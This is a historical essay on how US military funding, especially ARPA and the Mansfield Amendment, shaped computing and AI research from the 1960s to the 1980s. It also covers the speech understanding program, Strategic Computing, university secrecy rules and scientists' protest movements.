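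Pake called Taylor for advice on the new center. Taylor told him that nobody good would work there if its purpose was to support SDS, which had no history of investing in computer research, and suggested bringing computers into the office instead. A few weeks later, Pake offered him a job. Taylor gave this account almost forty years later. He had left ARPA in the year the amendment passed, so the dates alone can't rule out a connection. But he described leaving one job because it was finished and another because it didn't suit him, not because a sponsor had turned against his research.

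The Berkeley group is the most important case, because it supplied nearly half of the first staff. Its members had used ARPA's money to develop an early time-sharing system at the University of California, Berkeley. Before going to Xerox, they started a company to build their own computers. It had investors by the late 1960s, but by 1971 it had collapsed, as Lampson said in another interview, *Butler Lampson*. The head of a computer-leasing firm that had invested in the company tried to persuade Lampson and others to stay, but Lampson thought the situation was "pretty hopeless at that time". Taylor had tried to get Xerox to start the center by buying the company.

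The researchers from SRI may fit the popular story better, since ARPA had funded their group directly. The group, led by Douglas Engelbart, was separate from SRI's AI center and worked on making computers more useful to individual people. Daily Tech News Show's *About Xerox PARC* (2024) reports that many of the early hires had helped with Engelbart's 1968 demonstration, and that Xerox attracted people who felt they had "hit a brick wall elsewhere". Worry about ARPA could have been part of that feeling, but a vague description written more than fifty years later is weak evidence that a particular law led them to move.

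Kay is the only recruit in the table who came from one of the four AI groups. ARPA had also supported his doctoral research at Utah, which described a computer that an individual could own. At Xerox he wanted a portable machine that children could use, and by 1972 he had a budget of about $250,000 for hardware. IPTO had encouraged such ideas more than most sponsors had, but it mainly funded large machines that many people shared, so Xerox may simply have been a better place to pursue a personal computer.

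Pay may have mattered too, but the recruits talked more about the work in their recollections. Taylor guessed that the Berkeley researchers had compared their options and decided that "living in Palo Alto is not all that bad". The first offices were in a small rented building with rented desks and no receptionist. Managers didn't assign projects. Anyone with an idea tried to persuade colleagues to help, and a project's support depended on how many joined.

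This was close to the way IPTO had treated its best groups, and the recruits kept many of their ties to the community that ARPA had created. They wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by SDS's main rival, because BBN had written a good operating system for it under an ARPA contract. Xerox managers were embarrassed by the idea and proposed an SDS machine. The researchers ended the argument by building their own copy of the PDP-10, which they connected to the ARPA network.

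The amendment may still have had an indirect effect. According to Telepolis, Alan Blue, an administrator at IPTO, recalled that the office's "political and budget climate changed" while he was there. Taylor said that IPTO's work on time-sharing had begun to taper off by the time he left, so the Berkeley researchers may have had less reason to return to a university when their company failed. Across all fields, young scientists with DoD money were more likely than their peers to leave universities. But the amendment had at most a minor influence on the Xerox center. Xerox had decided to hire computer scientists for its own reasons, and the largest group of recruits needed jobs because a private company had failed.

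According to IEEE Spectrum, nearly half of the world's top 100 computer scientists worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center by the mid-1970s. The ranking is unattributed, and the figure is hard to believe because MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon still had leading groups. Still, the center was strong enough to draw talent away from universities. Xerox also donated ten of its Alto personal computers to Stanford, where they inspired the desktop machine that led to Sun Microsystems.

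### Other moves to companies

Some researchers started companies without leaving their universities. David Evans ran the ARPA-funded graphics center at Utah and recruited Ivan Sutherland, who had run IPTO before Taylor. The two founded a computer graphics company in Salt Lake City.

Roberts left ARPA in September 1973 for Telenet, a new company selling the kind of networking the ARPA network had demonstrated. Licklider returned from MIT to replace him in January 1974, so people were also moving from universities into government.

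James and Janet Baker are the clearest example of AI researchers who moved. As graduate students, they left Rockefeller University for Carnegie Mellon because Rockefeller had no speech experts and too little computing power. They joined the ARPA speech program and developed a way to recognize speech from the statistical patterns of sounds and words. In 1975 they finished their doctorates and went to IBM, one of the few organizations still working on recognizing continuous speech with a large vocabulary.

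ARPA's decisions probably limited the Bakers' later choices. After the five years, it ended the speech program without funding the planned second phase, partly because its managers and the researchers disagreed about whether the systems had met their goals. But the Bakers had already gone to IBM by then. They left in 1979 because they thought IBM was too slow to turn simpler systems into products, and joined a speech company owned by the oil company Exxon. When Exxon left the business, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1986 ARPA began giving Dragon contracts, so the military was funding the researchers' work in industry.

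Xerox in turn lost people to other companies. Larry Tesler, who had helped show the Alto to Apple's managers, joined Apple in July 1980, and Kay went to the video game company Atari the same year. Others started businesses based on their work at Xerox. Robert Metcalfe founded the networking company 3Com, and Charles Geschke and John Warnock founded Adobe. IEEE Spectrum reports that Xerox's failure to use the center's inventions was a sore point throughout its history.

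The movement into industry lasted much longer than the dispute over military research. The share of new computer science PhDs who took their first job in industry rose steadily from 1975 to 1995, and the National Academies Press chapter attributes the rise to strong demand from companies.

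## Did funding pressure change what AI researchers worked on?

Yes. In the 1960s ARPA funded its main AI groups with few conditions. By the late 1970s it expected them to meet stated targets and to spend part of their time on problems the military had chosen. The Mansfield Amendment added to this pressure, but disappointment with AI and a change of director at ARPA probably had more effect.

### From general terms to stated goals

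Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that in the 1960s his group told ARPA only "in sort of general terms" what it planned to do. Once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it". His remark appears in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that ARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished.

In 1969, Lawrence Roberts began to change how ARPA funded AI. He set up a formal AI program, and ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) had to justify each of its subprograms. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) reports that ARPA then asked its researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results. The researchers began to feel constrained, and the Council thinks they were partly right.

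### A target for speech

The speech understanding program, which ran from 1971 to 1976, was the first big trial of the new approach. Roberts wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words from any speaker. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against the program. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had already attacked the "untrustworthy engineers" who thought a machine could follow continuous speech. Roberts went ahead, but his advisers, who included Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room on a single subject.

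The advisers also set numerical targets that outsiders could check. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Raj Reddy, who led the speech work at Carnegie Mellon, lists them. Within five years, a system had to keep its "semantic errors", meaning mistakes about what the speaker meant, below 10 percent, so it could mishear a word and still pass if it understood the request. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

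Reddy's group built a series of systems and expected to throw the early ones away:

- **Hearsay-I (1972)** had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which shared their guesses through a common store of data, the "blackboard". When the subject was chess, it used the position on the board to rule out moves that made no sense. Across a range of tasks, it got 69 percent of sentences wrong.
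- **Dragon (1974)**, by James Baker, combined this knowledge in one network, in which each path was a sentence the speaker might say. It searched every path for the best match. The error rate fell to 51 percent, but Dragon ran 5 to 10 times slower.
- **Harpy (1976)** kept the network but at each step dropped all except the most promising paths, a method now known as beam search. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, its semantic error rate was 5 percent, and it ran about ten times faster than the target required.

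Harpy beat ARPA's performance targets, but the other final systems did worse. Hearsay-II, which the Carnegie Mellon group considered its main research effort, had a semantic error rate of 16 percent with the same grammar as Harpy and 26 percent with a more complex one. The company BBN demonstrated a system named Hear What I Mean. SRI and System Development Corporation jointly built another, but nobody tested it.

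The target thus favored the narrower design. The researchers meant Hearsay-II to handle sentences outside a fixed grammar, which Harpy couldn't do, but ARPA's target didn't measure that ability. Harpy's accuracy also depended on fitting it to individual speakers. In a separate test on spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when it used general sound patterns for 20 speakers instead of patterns fitted to each one.

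ARPA had committed $15 million to the first five years but dropped the planned second phase. Its managers and researchers had not fully agreed at the outset how to run the tests, so they could still argue about whether anyone had passed. According to Roland and Shiman, ARPA's director, George Heilmeier, cut speech research drastically because it had missed its benchmarks. Reddy called the program one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true "on time and within budget". He was judging his own project, but the published figures match the targets. Licklider thought the program "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it hadn't produced an impressive enough demonstration. Newell and Norberg's *Allen Newell Interview* (1991) also covers Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, especially speech recognition.

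The program gave AI researchers a firm goal without making their work especially military. Harpy's task was to retrieve documents. SRI's 1975 report to ARPA, *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, Robinson and colleagues), carries a 6.1 research budget code. Others studied the military uses. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, written for a RAND Corporation project on voice processing for defense, Turn (1974) predicted that talking to computers would be technically and economically feasible within a few years.

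### The end of Shakey

A stated military purpose didn't protect a project either. SRI had presented its robot, Shakey, as a step toward machines that could work in a hostile environment, a purpose that would easily have satisfied the Mansfield Amendment. Shakey moved between rooms and pushed blocks around. Its planning program, STRIPS, held a description of the rooms and a list of possible actions, with the conditions each action required and the changes it would cause. The program searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal.

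Making the robot work required basic research in planning, machine vision and language. The National Research Council thinks SRI's planning and vision research had lasting value, but says ARPA's changing expectations exposed the AI center to substantial criticism.

Work on Shakey ended in 1972. SRI's AI researchers moved to projects that didn't need a robot, including the speech program and a computer "consultant" that would talk a novice through repairing a machine. These projects could draw on what SRI had learned about planning and language, but they had more obvious users than a robot that pushed blocks.

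### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, a civilian body that funded university science. He suggested that AI's successes came from modeling work in older disciplines, and he criticized robotics most sharply. British support for AI then fell, although Britain had no law like the Mansfield Amendment.

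The report also led the DoD to appoint its own panel, the American Study Group, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. ARPA retreated from robotics after these reports. Shakey had already ended by then, but the retreat helps explain why ARPA didn't pay for a successor.

Britain is the closest available comparison, and it suggests that AI could lose support without any rule about military relevance. The two countries' decisions weren't independent, though, because the American panel was partly a response to the Lighthill report. British researchers lost money, whereas MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept most of theirs but came under pressure to produce results the military could use. The simplest explanation is that the American groups' main sponsor was the military. ARPA could respond to disappointing results by asking for different work, while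 a research council could only spend less on AI.

### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had invented a liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA, became ARPA's director around the start of 1975. Between the two jobs he worked at the Pentagon under John Foster, the DoD's research director, and the American Study Group's findings reached him there.

Heilmeier thought ARPA had turned into "NSF West", a copy of the NSF on the Pentagon's side of the Potomac River. He read every ARPA order, the document that released money for a project, although some of his predecessors had stopped doing so. In an interview for ARPA, Heilmeier (2007) listed the questions that he asked about each proposal:

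- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If you succeed completely, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, and how much will it cost?
- What are the midterm and final exams?

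DARPA still uses a version of the list, the *Heilmeier Catechism*. Its fourth question is who cares and what difference success would make, with no mention of national security. The six questions that Roland and Shiman give don't mention it either. Heilmeier may therefore have remembered a more military wording than he used at the time, but his dealings with AI researchers leave little doubt that he wanted military results.

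A visitor from one university told Heilmeier that his job as director was to deliver the money, not to ask questions or hold researchers accountable for results. Heilmeier complained that AI groups sent him neither interesting proposals nor reports he could use to judge their progress, so he gave them problems to solve. One was to identify Morse code operators by their "fist", the individual way each person taps the key. Another was to automate reading the wavy lines that underwater listening equipment drew on paper, which a few skilled Navy staff could use to recognize a submarine. He considered both results reasonably successful. In return for this work, he agreed to continue funding basic AI research.

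The Morse code and submarine projects are the clearest examples of military needs changing the agenda. Heilmeier also promoted a simulated Navy command center and computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI research. Roland and Shiman report that Heilmeier drove Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, out of the agency and replaced him with David Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics. AI researchers resisted Russell's appointment but eventually learned to work with him.

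IPTO also continued its shift toward applied research, which had begun before Heilmeier arrived. According to Roland and Shiman, basic research made up about 60 percent of its spending at the start of the 1970s and 42 percent in the fiscal 1980 budget. They date more of the change to Heilmeier's years than the National Research Council's history does.

### How much did the amendment cause?

Roberts, who ran IPTO when the amendment passed, provides the best evidence that it mattered. He said that it "forced us to generate considerable paperwork" and led the office to do more development work, to have a mix of projects it could defend. IPTO also emphasized AI's possible impact over its theory in its submissions to Congress. If his memory is right, the amendment changed some of the projects IPTO chose as well as how it described them. The National Research Council adds that the amendment, and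 the mood in which Congress passed it, encouraged some members to question AI research, particularly programs that played chess and checkers.

Roland and Shiman overstate the amendment when they call it a ban on basic research. ARPA had already been reviewing its projects for military value before the law existed, and it dropped none because of the law. Heilmeier's demands came more than four years after Congress had softened the wording. Most of his questions, such as those about cost, risk and exams, had nothing to do with the amendment, so a project could be relevant to the military and still fail them.

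The preferences of individual directors seem to have mattered more than the Mansfield Amendment. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, ARPA took a narrow view of its duty to be useful to the armed services under Heilmeier, and again under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Tether often funded a project past a certain stage only if one of the services had budgeted money to continue it. The amendment can hardly explain Tether's approach, since Congress had relaxed it more than thirty years earlier.

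AI's leaders had also made bold predictions in the 1950s and 1960s that they couldn't fulfill, and the public heard even bolder ones. Roland and Shiman blame many of the disappointments on weak computers. They cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, while computers in the late 1970s managed about 20 million. Any estimate for the brain is very uncertain, but the gap was large enough that ARPA's managers had good reason to ask what results they could expect soon.

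ARPA's inflation-adjusted budget also fell from 1970 to 1976, so any director would have had to choose between projects. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had made Congress suspicious of the executive branch. The amendment gave managers one more reason to prefer work with an obvious practical use, and its influence was probably greatest under Roberts, before the Lighthill report and Heilmeier's arrival.

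### Strategic Computing

Military funding for AI grew quickly in the 1980s. Science for the People was already describing a concerted effort to bring the military and academic science closer together. At ARPA, Robert Kahn was trying to restore IPTO's funding for basic research. Robert Cooper, who became ARPA's director in 1981, was better than Kahn at selling a large program in Washington and more interested in engineering and practical use. In October 1981, Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with humanlike intelligence, which gave both men a strong argument for more funding.

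ARPA announced the Strategic Computing program in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The program was meant to advance AI and computer hardware, train more researchers and move university work into the defense industry. It also had three military applications, one for each service:

- **Army:** a land vehicle that could drive itself
- **Air Force:** a "pilot's associate" to help the crew of a combat aircraft
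- **Navy:** a system for managing battles

About 60 percent of the program's money went to industry, a larger share than in ARPA's earlier AI programs. The program had 30 main contractors for software and AI, and more than 20 of them were established defense companies. The National Research Council gives these figures for all federal AI research, including Strategic Computing:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
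| Total | $106 million | $274 million |
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $62 million | $188 million |
| DoD share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| DoD share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

By these figures, the DoD paid for about 84 percent of federal AI research in both years, but the applied share of its AI money rose from about 64 percent to 78 percent. ARPA's spending on basic AI research still grew, from about $22 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, before dropping to $36 million in 1988. Researchers interested in theory therefore had more money available than before, even though theory was a smaller part of the program. The percentages are approximate because officials could be somewhat arbitrary in choosing budget categories.

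The program's results were mixed. Contractors struggled to reach their milestones, and the market for LISP machines collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations appeared. By the end of the decade, work on high-performance computing was shifting from AI toward problems such as weather prediction.

Speech research did better. ARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984, and this time managers and researchers agreed in advance how to test the systems. ARPA and the National Bureau of Standards ran yearly evaluations, and participants soon adopted whichever techniques had worked best. Critics thought the tests discouraged people from trying different approaches. A similar problem had come up in 1976, when Harpy did better on ARPA's measures than Hearsay-II, which was more flexible.

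### Did military money skew the field?

As the money returned, some computer scientists worried about who was choosing the research topics. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* describes a preliminary report on federal support by a committee of theorists from the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Funding for computer science from the DoD, NASA, the NSF and the Department of Energy had grown almost tenfold since 1976, from more than $50 million to an estimated $500 million or more. The theorists welcomed the growth but said the DoD's very large share raised serious questions about its influence on the field.

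Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger complaint in the magazine *Computers and People* in 1986. The NSF had funded 69 percent of basic academic research in computer science in 1976, but only about 31 percent in 1985, a smaller share than the DoD. After adding applied research and allowing $25 million for support from industry, states and other sources, Thompson concluded that military agencies directed more than half of all academic computer science. He published the same comparison in *Communications of the ACM* as "Military direction of academic CS research".

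Thompson also explained that funding affected researchers' choice of topics. A single DoD grant had once supported a department's work in AI, hardware, software and theory. Strategic Computing paid for AI and hardware together but left out traditional software, and most of Berkeley's theorists had just lost 15 percent of their NSF grant. Researchers who depended on the big military programs were also reluctant to criticize them. Thompson proposed that the NSF's governing board lobby Congress for civilian research projects on the same scale.

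Both comparisons begin in 1976, near the lowest point of DoD support for university research, so later military growth looks especially steep. The DoD's position in 1985 was partly a return to the pattern of the early 1970s. Thompson's figures also show a smaller role for the NSF in the 1980s than Flamm's do, perhaps because Thompson counted only academic research.

Thompson was too pessimistic about one of his examples, civilian networking. He complained that most federal money for networking had gone into turning the ARPA network into a military one, and he doubted that the United States would get a good civilian network without heavy federal spending. The NSF later built a civilian network, and the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) traces the Internet to both that network and ARPA's.

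The National Research Council also makes the best case for ARPA's methods, arguing that funding fundamental research together with the building of working systems kept the field healthy and demonstrated new technologies. The speech program fits this argument. It produced a system that met its targets, and researchers went on using Hearsay's blackboard and the statistical methods that Baker had applied in Dragon. A former ARPA director reportedly said that DART, an AI system that helped plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI. However, the Council draws on selected cases that mostly turned out well, and topics that nobody funded are much harder to study.

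Individual researchers may not have felt much pressure. Glantz and Albers found that Stanford's DoD-funded scientists saw their work as an objective search for truth. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined the DoD's calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and questioned whether basic research can be neatly separated from applied research. If they are right, a rising basic research budget is weak evidence that researchers are setting their own agenda.

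### Did the rule backfire?

Funding pressure probably changed, to some extent, what AI researchers worked on. The amendment restricted the DoD without giving civilian agencies the money to take over. AI researchers had few other sponsors, so most of them stayed with ARPA, and they had a new reason to choose projects with military uses, or at least to describe them that way. Heilmeier would probably have made most of his demands without the amendment, so it can explain only part of the change.

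The outcome for computer science as a whole was closer to what Mansfield wanted, at least for a few years. By 1976 the NSF was paying for most basic academic research, while the DoD concentrated on applied work. Military influence on the whole field had probably fallen, although the research the DoD still funded had become more military. Strategic Computing then brought back military money on a much larger scale, without the freedom researchers had in the 1960s.

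## What rules and norms did computing researchers adopt?

Computing researchers wrote few binding rules. Universities set the written limits on secret work, which applied to all departments, and in 1985 President Reagan told federal agencies to keep most of the research they funded open. Computing researchers instead developed professional habits, such as speaking out about the uses of their work and, in the 1980s, refusing money from a program that many of them thought couldn't succeed. The rules have lasted better than the habits, but they mainly cover universities, and companies now do much of the leading AI research.

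### How universities came to limit secret research

Universities had doubts about classified research long before the Vietnam War, but they allowed themselves broad exceptions. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) reprints the successive versions of MIT's rule.

| Edition | When MIT would accept classified work on campus |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Only for "exceptional and important reasons" |
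| 1952 | Only in a national emergency, and only if nobody else could do the work more effectively |
| 1961 | For work of great national importance that didn't unduly reduce teaching and open research |
| 1966 | "Only in the most exceptional circumstances", with the Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories exempt |
| 1975 | Only with the provost's prior approval, with Lincoln exempt |
| 1990 | Only in "very rare instances" that were crucial to MIT's educational mission and necessary for the national good |

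The written rule for the main campus was therefore already strict three years before the 1969 protests. MIT had already moved classified work from its campus electronics laboratory to Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s, and in the 1960s the faculty of its Center for International Studies decided to phase out secret projects. The protests probably did more to make people follow the rule than to create it. From 1975 to 2002, MIT's provosts approved no exceptions, and by the end of that period the campus held no secret documents.

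After the September 11 attacks in 2001, MIT asked a faculty committee whether it should still bar classified research from campus. The committee, whose members included Harvey Sapolsky, a historian of the Office of Naval Research, recommended keeping the ban and said no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. But it also recommended that MIT hold clearances for professors who needed them, and let them use secret material at Lincoln Laboratory or at Draper, the laboratory MIT had given up over its missile work.

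Stanford's rule had a more abrupt origin. In 1966 the university admitted that its electronics laboratories had been studying communications and surveillance for the Central Intelligence Agency for eight years. According to Leslie, Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's electronics research, defended such work as part of academic freedom. Terman added that Harvard officially banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. After a year of study, a faculty committee largely endorsed existing practice, including students' participation. In September 1967 Stanford restricted secret theses but not secret research. It adopted a general ban only in response to the laboratory occupation of April 1969.

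Under Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), which the faculty senate last amended in 2016, a project counts as secret if any of these is true:

- Stanford can't publish part of the contract or grant.
- The sponsor is likely to hold up publication for more than about 90 days.
- The project depends so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access couldn't take part in all the intellectually significant work.

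Stanford also refuses contracts that would stop it from disclosing the sponsor, the general nature of the work or the results. Researchers can use restricted security data if they are peripheral to the project. The other exceptions mostly concern privacy, patents and companies' confidential information. The dean of research can approve longer delays in publication.

Both rules restrict secrecy but not the purpose of the research. A Stanford professor could do unclassified research for a missile program, as long as anyone could read the results. Secrecy rules were much easier to apply than MIT's attempted distinction between weapons and other technology, but they did not address the protesters' objection to what the research was for.

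Rules at other universities varied. The University of Oregon's *Research* (1967) policy on classified work began with a faculty vote two years before the Stanford and MIT protests. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) bars classified research and traces the principle of openness to a 1974 faculty report. The University of California has no systemwide ban on classified work by its staff, and its chancellors can make exceptions to the usual freedom to publish.

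### The 1985 directive

A university could refuse secret contracts, but the government could still try to restrict unclassified research. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened in the late 1970s, officials began using export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to keep foreign scientists out of meetings and block the publication of some papers. The presidents of five research universities protested in 1981. The next year a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology but very little of it through universities.

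In 1984 the DoD proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict the publication of some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Stanford and Caltech told the White House that their universities would refuse work under those terms. Their threat seems to have helped, but Richard DeLauer, the DoD's head of research, also took their side.

In September 1985 Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which scientists had long awaited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research or industrial development. Under the directive, the results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires an agency to control them, it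 must classify them.

The directive aimed to remove the category between open and secret research, in which work was officially open but a sponsor could still hold it back. The government could still make research secret, and an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes" left export control law in place. Agencies also kept trying to revive the middle category. Chan and colleagues reported in 2002 that research sponsors were asking universities to limit access to "sensitive" information, a term with no formal definition.

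The directive is still federal policy. COGR, an association of research universities, reported during the second Trump administration that the DoD had reaffirmed its commitment to it. But Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes its premise that openness is a strategic advantage as "under pressure", mainly because of concern about China. The newer restrictions concern whom researchers work with more than what they publish:

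- Since the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the DoD can't fund universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU).
- The NSF plans to bar the use of its money for research with entities that the DoD and other agencies have flagged as security risks, as AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported.
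- In October 2026 the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, proposed suspending universities that break research security rules, without waiting for a court conviction. AIP's *The Week of Oct 19, 2026* (2026) adds that he had also asked the DoD to list more than 100 additional Chinese institutions.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to protect research from foreign theft without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". The directive allows limits set by statute, but an agency's own limits on collaboration are harder to reconcile with it because it protects the conduct of unclassified research as well as its publication.

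### March 4, 1969

The best-known protest by scientists began at a dinner in the fall of 1968, where a few MIT physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to work until the Vietnam War ended. They settled on stopping research for one day. On November 20, three of them (Joel Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl) took a draft statement to a visiting physics professor, Kurt Gottfried, who rewrote it and showed it to colleagues. Murray Eden, an MIT engineering professor who helped organize the event, tells the story in Allen's *March 4* (1970), the published record of the talks.

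The students wanted to protest the war and needed the professors' prestige. The professors were mostly liberals who shared the students' anger about Vietnam but were much more worried about harming MIT. In January the students drafted an open letter urging Lee DuBridge, the new presidential science adviser, to tie universities more closely to civilian departments than to the DoD. The faculty refused to let them send it on behalf of everyone who had signed the March 4 statement. Then *Science* magazine called the event a "strike", which alarmed other professors, many of whom saw research as a way of life rather than a job they could walk out of.

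The students and faculty split into separate organizations. Most of the students belonged to the Science Action Coordinating Committee, which later pressed MIT to stop weapons research. The faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The UCS statement called for turning research away from military technology toward "pressing environmental and social problems" and asked students to think hard before helping to build destructive weapons.

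The 48 original faculty sponsors included two prominent computer scientists, Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversational program ELIZA. Their listing as sponsors is weak evidence that they stopped work for the day, because MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969) record that several listed sponsors hadn't approved the draft and would object to calling for a stoppage, although they probably all favored a public discussion.

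Accounts differ on how much the protesters conceded. In his book review *Speaking Truth to Power*, Bunk argues that the faculty weakened the strike by persuading the administration to endorse a day of reflection. According to Eden, the faculty discussed an official MIT event with colleagues but decided against it, partly because nobody had consulted the students, and kept the call for a stoppage. Eden is probably more reliable on the negotiations because he was there and wrote within a year. Bunk is right, though, that the event became milder than the students had planned. In CAI's *MIT Marks 50th Anniversary of Protest that Launched Union of Concerned Scientists*, Chodos also remembers professors suggesting something less confrontational than a strike.

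Eden wrote that stopping all basic research might embarrass the government but would have no immediate effect on the industries that supplied the war. Bunk doubts that the talks led MIT to give up the Draper laboratory, since administrators seriously considered doing so only after students tried to force their way into the building. The longest-lasting result was the UCS, which became a permanent organization working on nuclear weapons, energy and the environment. Another group from the same period, Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, became Science for the People, whose magazine was still attacking military research in the 1980s.

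### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computing researchers formed a lasting organization, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It grew out of an electronic mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto center started in 1981 to discuss the danger of nuclear war, and it became a formal organization in 1983. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked at Lincoln Laboratory and then helped build the ARPA network at BBN. Another early member, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, much later co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. CPSR's leaders thus included people who had benefited from military funding or worked in a laboratory with many others who had.

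CPSR relied on its members' expertise more than the March 4 organizers had. Its members could speak with authority about what software was likely to get wrong. The group warned that computer errors could start a nuclear war by accident, and it criticized ARPA's Strategic Computing program for expecting AI to make reliable decisions in the confusion of battle.

This approach suited the argument over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defense program. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a DoD panel on the program's computing. He had long consulted for the Navy and did not object to military work in general. He argued that the software would have to work the first time, in a battle nobody could rehearse, so the country could never trust it. That October, at MIT, he and Weizenbaum debated two supporters of the program's computing research.

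Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a pledge the same year. Signers promised not to seek or accept missile-defense money and argued that a shield able to protect the whole population wasn't technically feasible. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including roughly 3,700 professors and senior researchers. More than half of the faculty in the 20 leading physics departments had signed. Later counts put the total at about 7,000.

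The pledge was a much larger commitment than March 4 because it asked people to give up funding instead of a day's work. But many signers might never have applied for the funding, and refusing it slows a program only if no one else takes it. The pledge was also mainly a physicists' movement, so it is weaker evidence about computing than the Parnas debate. Because it named a single program, it had no obvious use once that program ended in 1993. CPSR turned to subjects such as privacy and electronic voting and dissolved in 2013.

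### Who is responsible for how research is used?

These protests drew on different ideas about what scientists are responsible for. At the March 4 meeting, Noam Chomsky argued that individuals are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they do or fail to do, so the scientists whom the government asked to build a missile defense could refuse and persuade others to refuse. Feigenbaum asked the audience to imagine a child being tortured in the next room, and then asked how near the room had to be for them to be responsible.

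This argument depends mostly on what counts as "foreseeable." An engineer who designs a missile's guidance system can clearly foresee how it will be used, but it is much less clear that a programmer writing a general language for AI can, since its eventual users might be doctors or generals. Parnas avoided part of this difficulty by asking whether the work could do what its sponsor was paying for, which a specialist could answer without predicting how a war would go.

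Many researchers held that open basic research is neutral whoever pays for it, because anyone can use published results, including the sponsor's critics. George Gamota, a DoD research official, pointed out in 1980 that 20 Nobel Prize winners of the previous decade had done their prize-winning work with Pentagon support, which at least shows that military money can fund excellent science. But the Corson panel defended open research on the ground that American security depended on it. If so, openness helps the military as well as science, and the military has more means than most readers to use published results.

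The Stanford contract study led to a third view, that a funder can steer a whole field by choosing which proposals to fund, even when each project is objective. In 1981, Science for the People extended the argument from projects to careers. A professor might get a research grant, consulting fees, summer work and eventually an advisory board seat from the same sponsor. Through its program for university electronics centers, which had 14 programs at 13 schools, the DoD deliberately looked for researchers who could "perceive DOD needs". At any given time, about 200 tenured professors were spending a sabbatical or a summer at the Naval Research Laboratory.

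The magazine was openly hostile to the military, and the same facts would also fit the simpler explanation that people who already liked military problems found a sponsor who did too. The argument that sponsors steer research has better support in AI, where the research changed after ARPA's managers changed their demands. If this argument is right, openness rules don't address the problem, because a sponsor can steer research without secrecy. Individual refusal doesn't solve it either when other applicants want the money. The remedy would be a sponsor with different aims, which is close to what Mansfield had proposed.

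### What survived the move into companies?

Social disapproval of military work seems to have faded within about a decade. Jason, a group of mostly academic physicists who advise the DoD, had trouble recruiting for much of the 1970s, but Science for the People reported that Jason's membership was growing again by 1981. Written rules lasted longer because universities had staff to apply them. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* still allows restrictive clauses only in rare cases under the open-research rule.

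These rules never bound companies. The 1985 directive excludes proprietary research by definition, and a company can withhold its own results without anyone's permission. A laboratory that keeps its methods private indefinitely would fail Stanford's test on publication alone, whoever its customers were.

This conflict appeared early in computing, at MIT's AI laboratory. Around 1981 a new company, Symbolics, hired many of the laboratory's programmers to build LISP machines, and it soon restricted how MIT could share the company's improvements to the machines' software. Richard Stallman, a programmer who stayed at the laboratory, spent much of the next two years rewriting those improvements so that others could use them. In 1983 he announced a project to create an operating system that anyone could copy and change, which began the free software movement. The movement preserved openness through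 its own licenses, but by then most of the laboratory's best programmers had gone to Symbolics.

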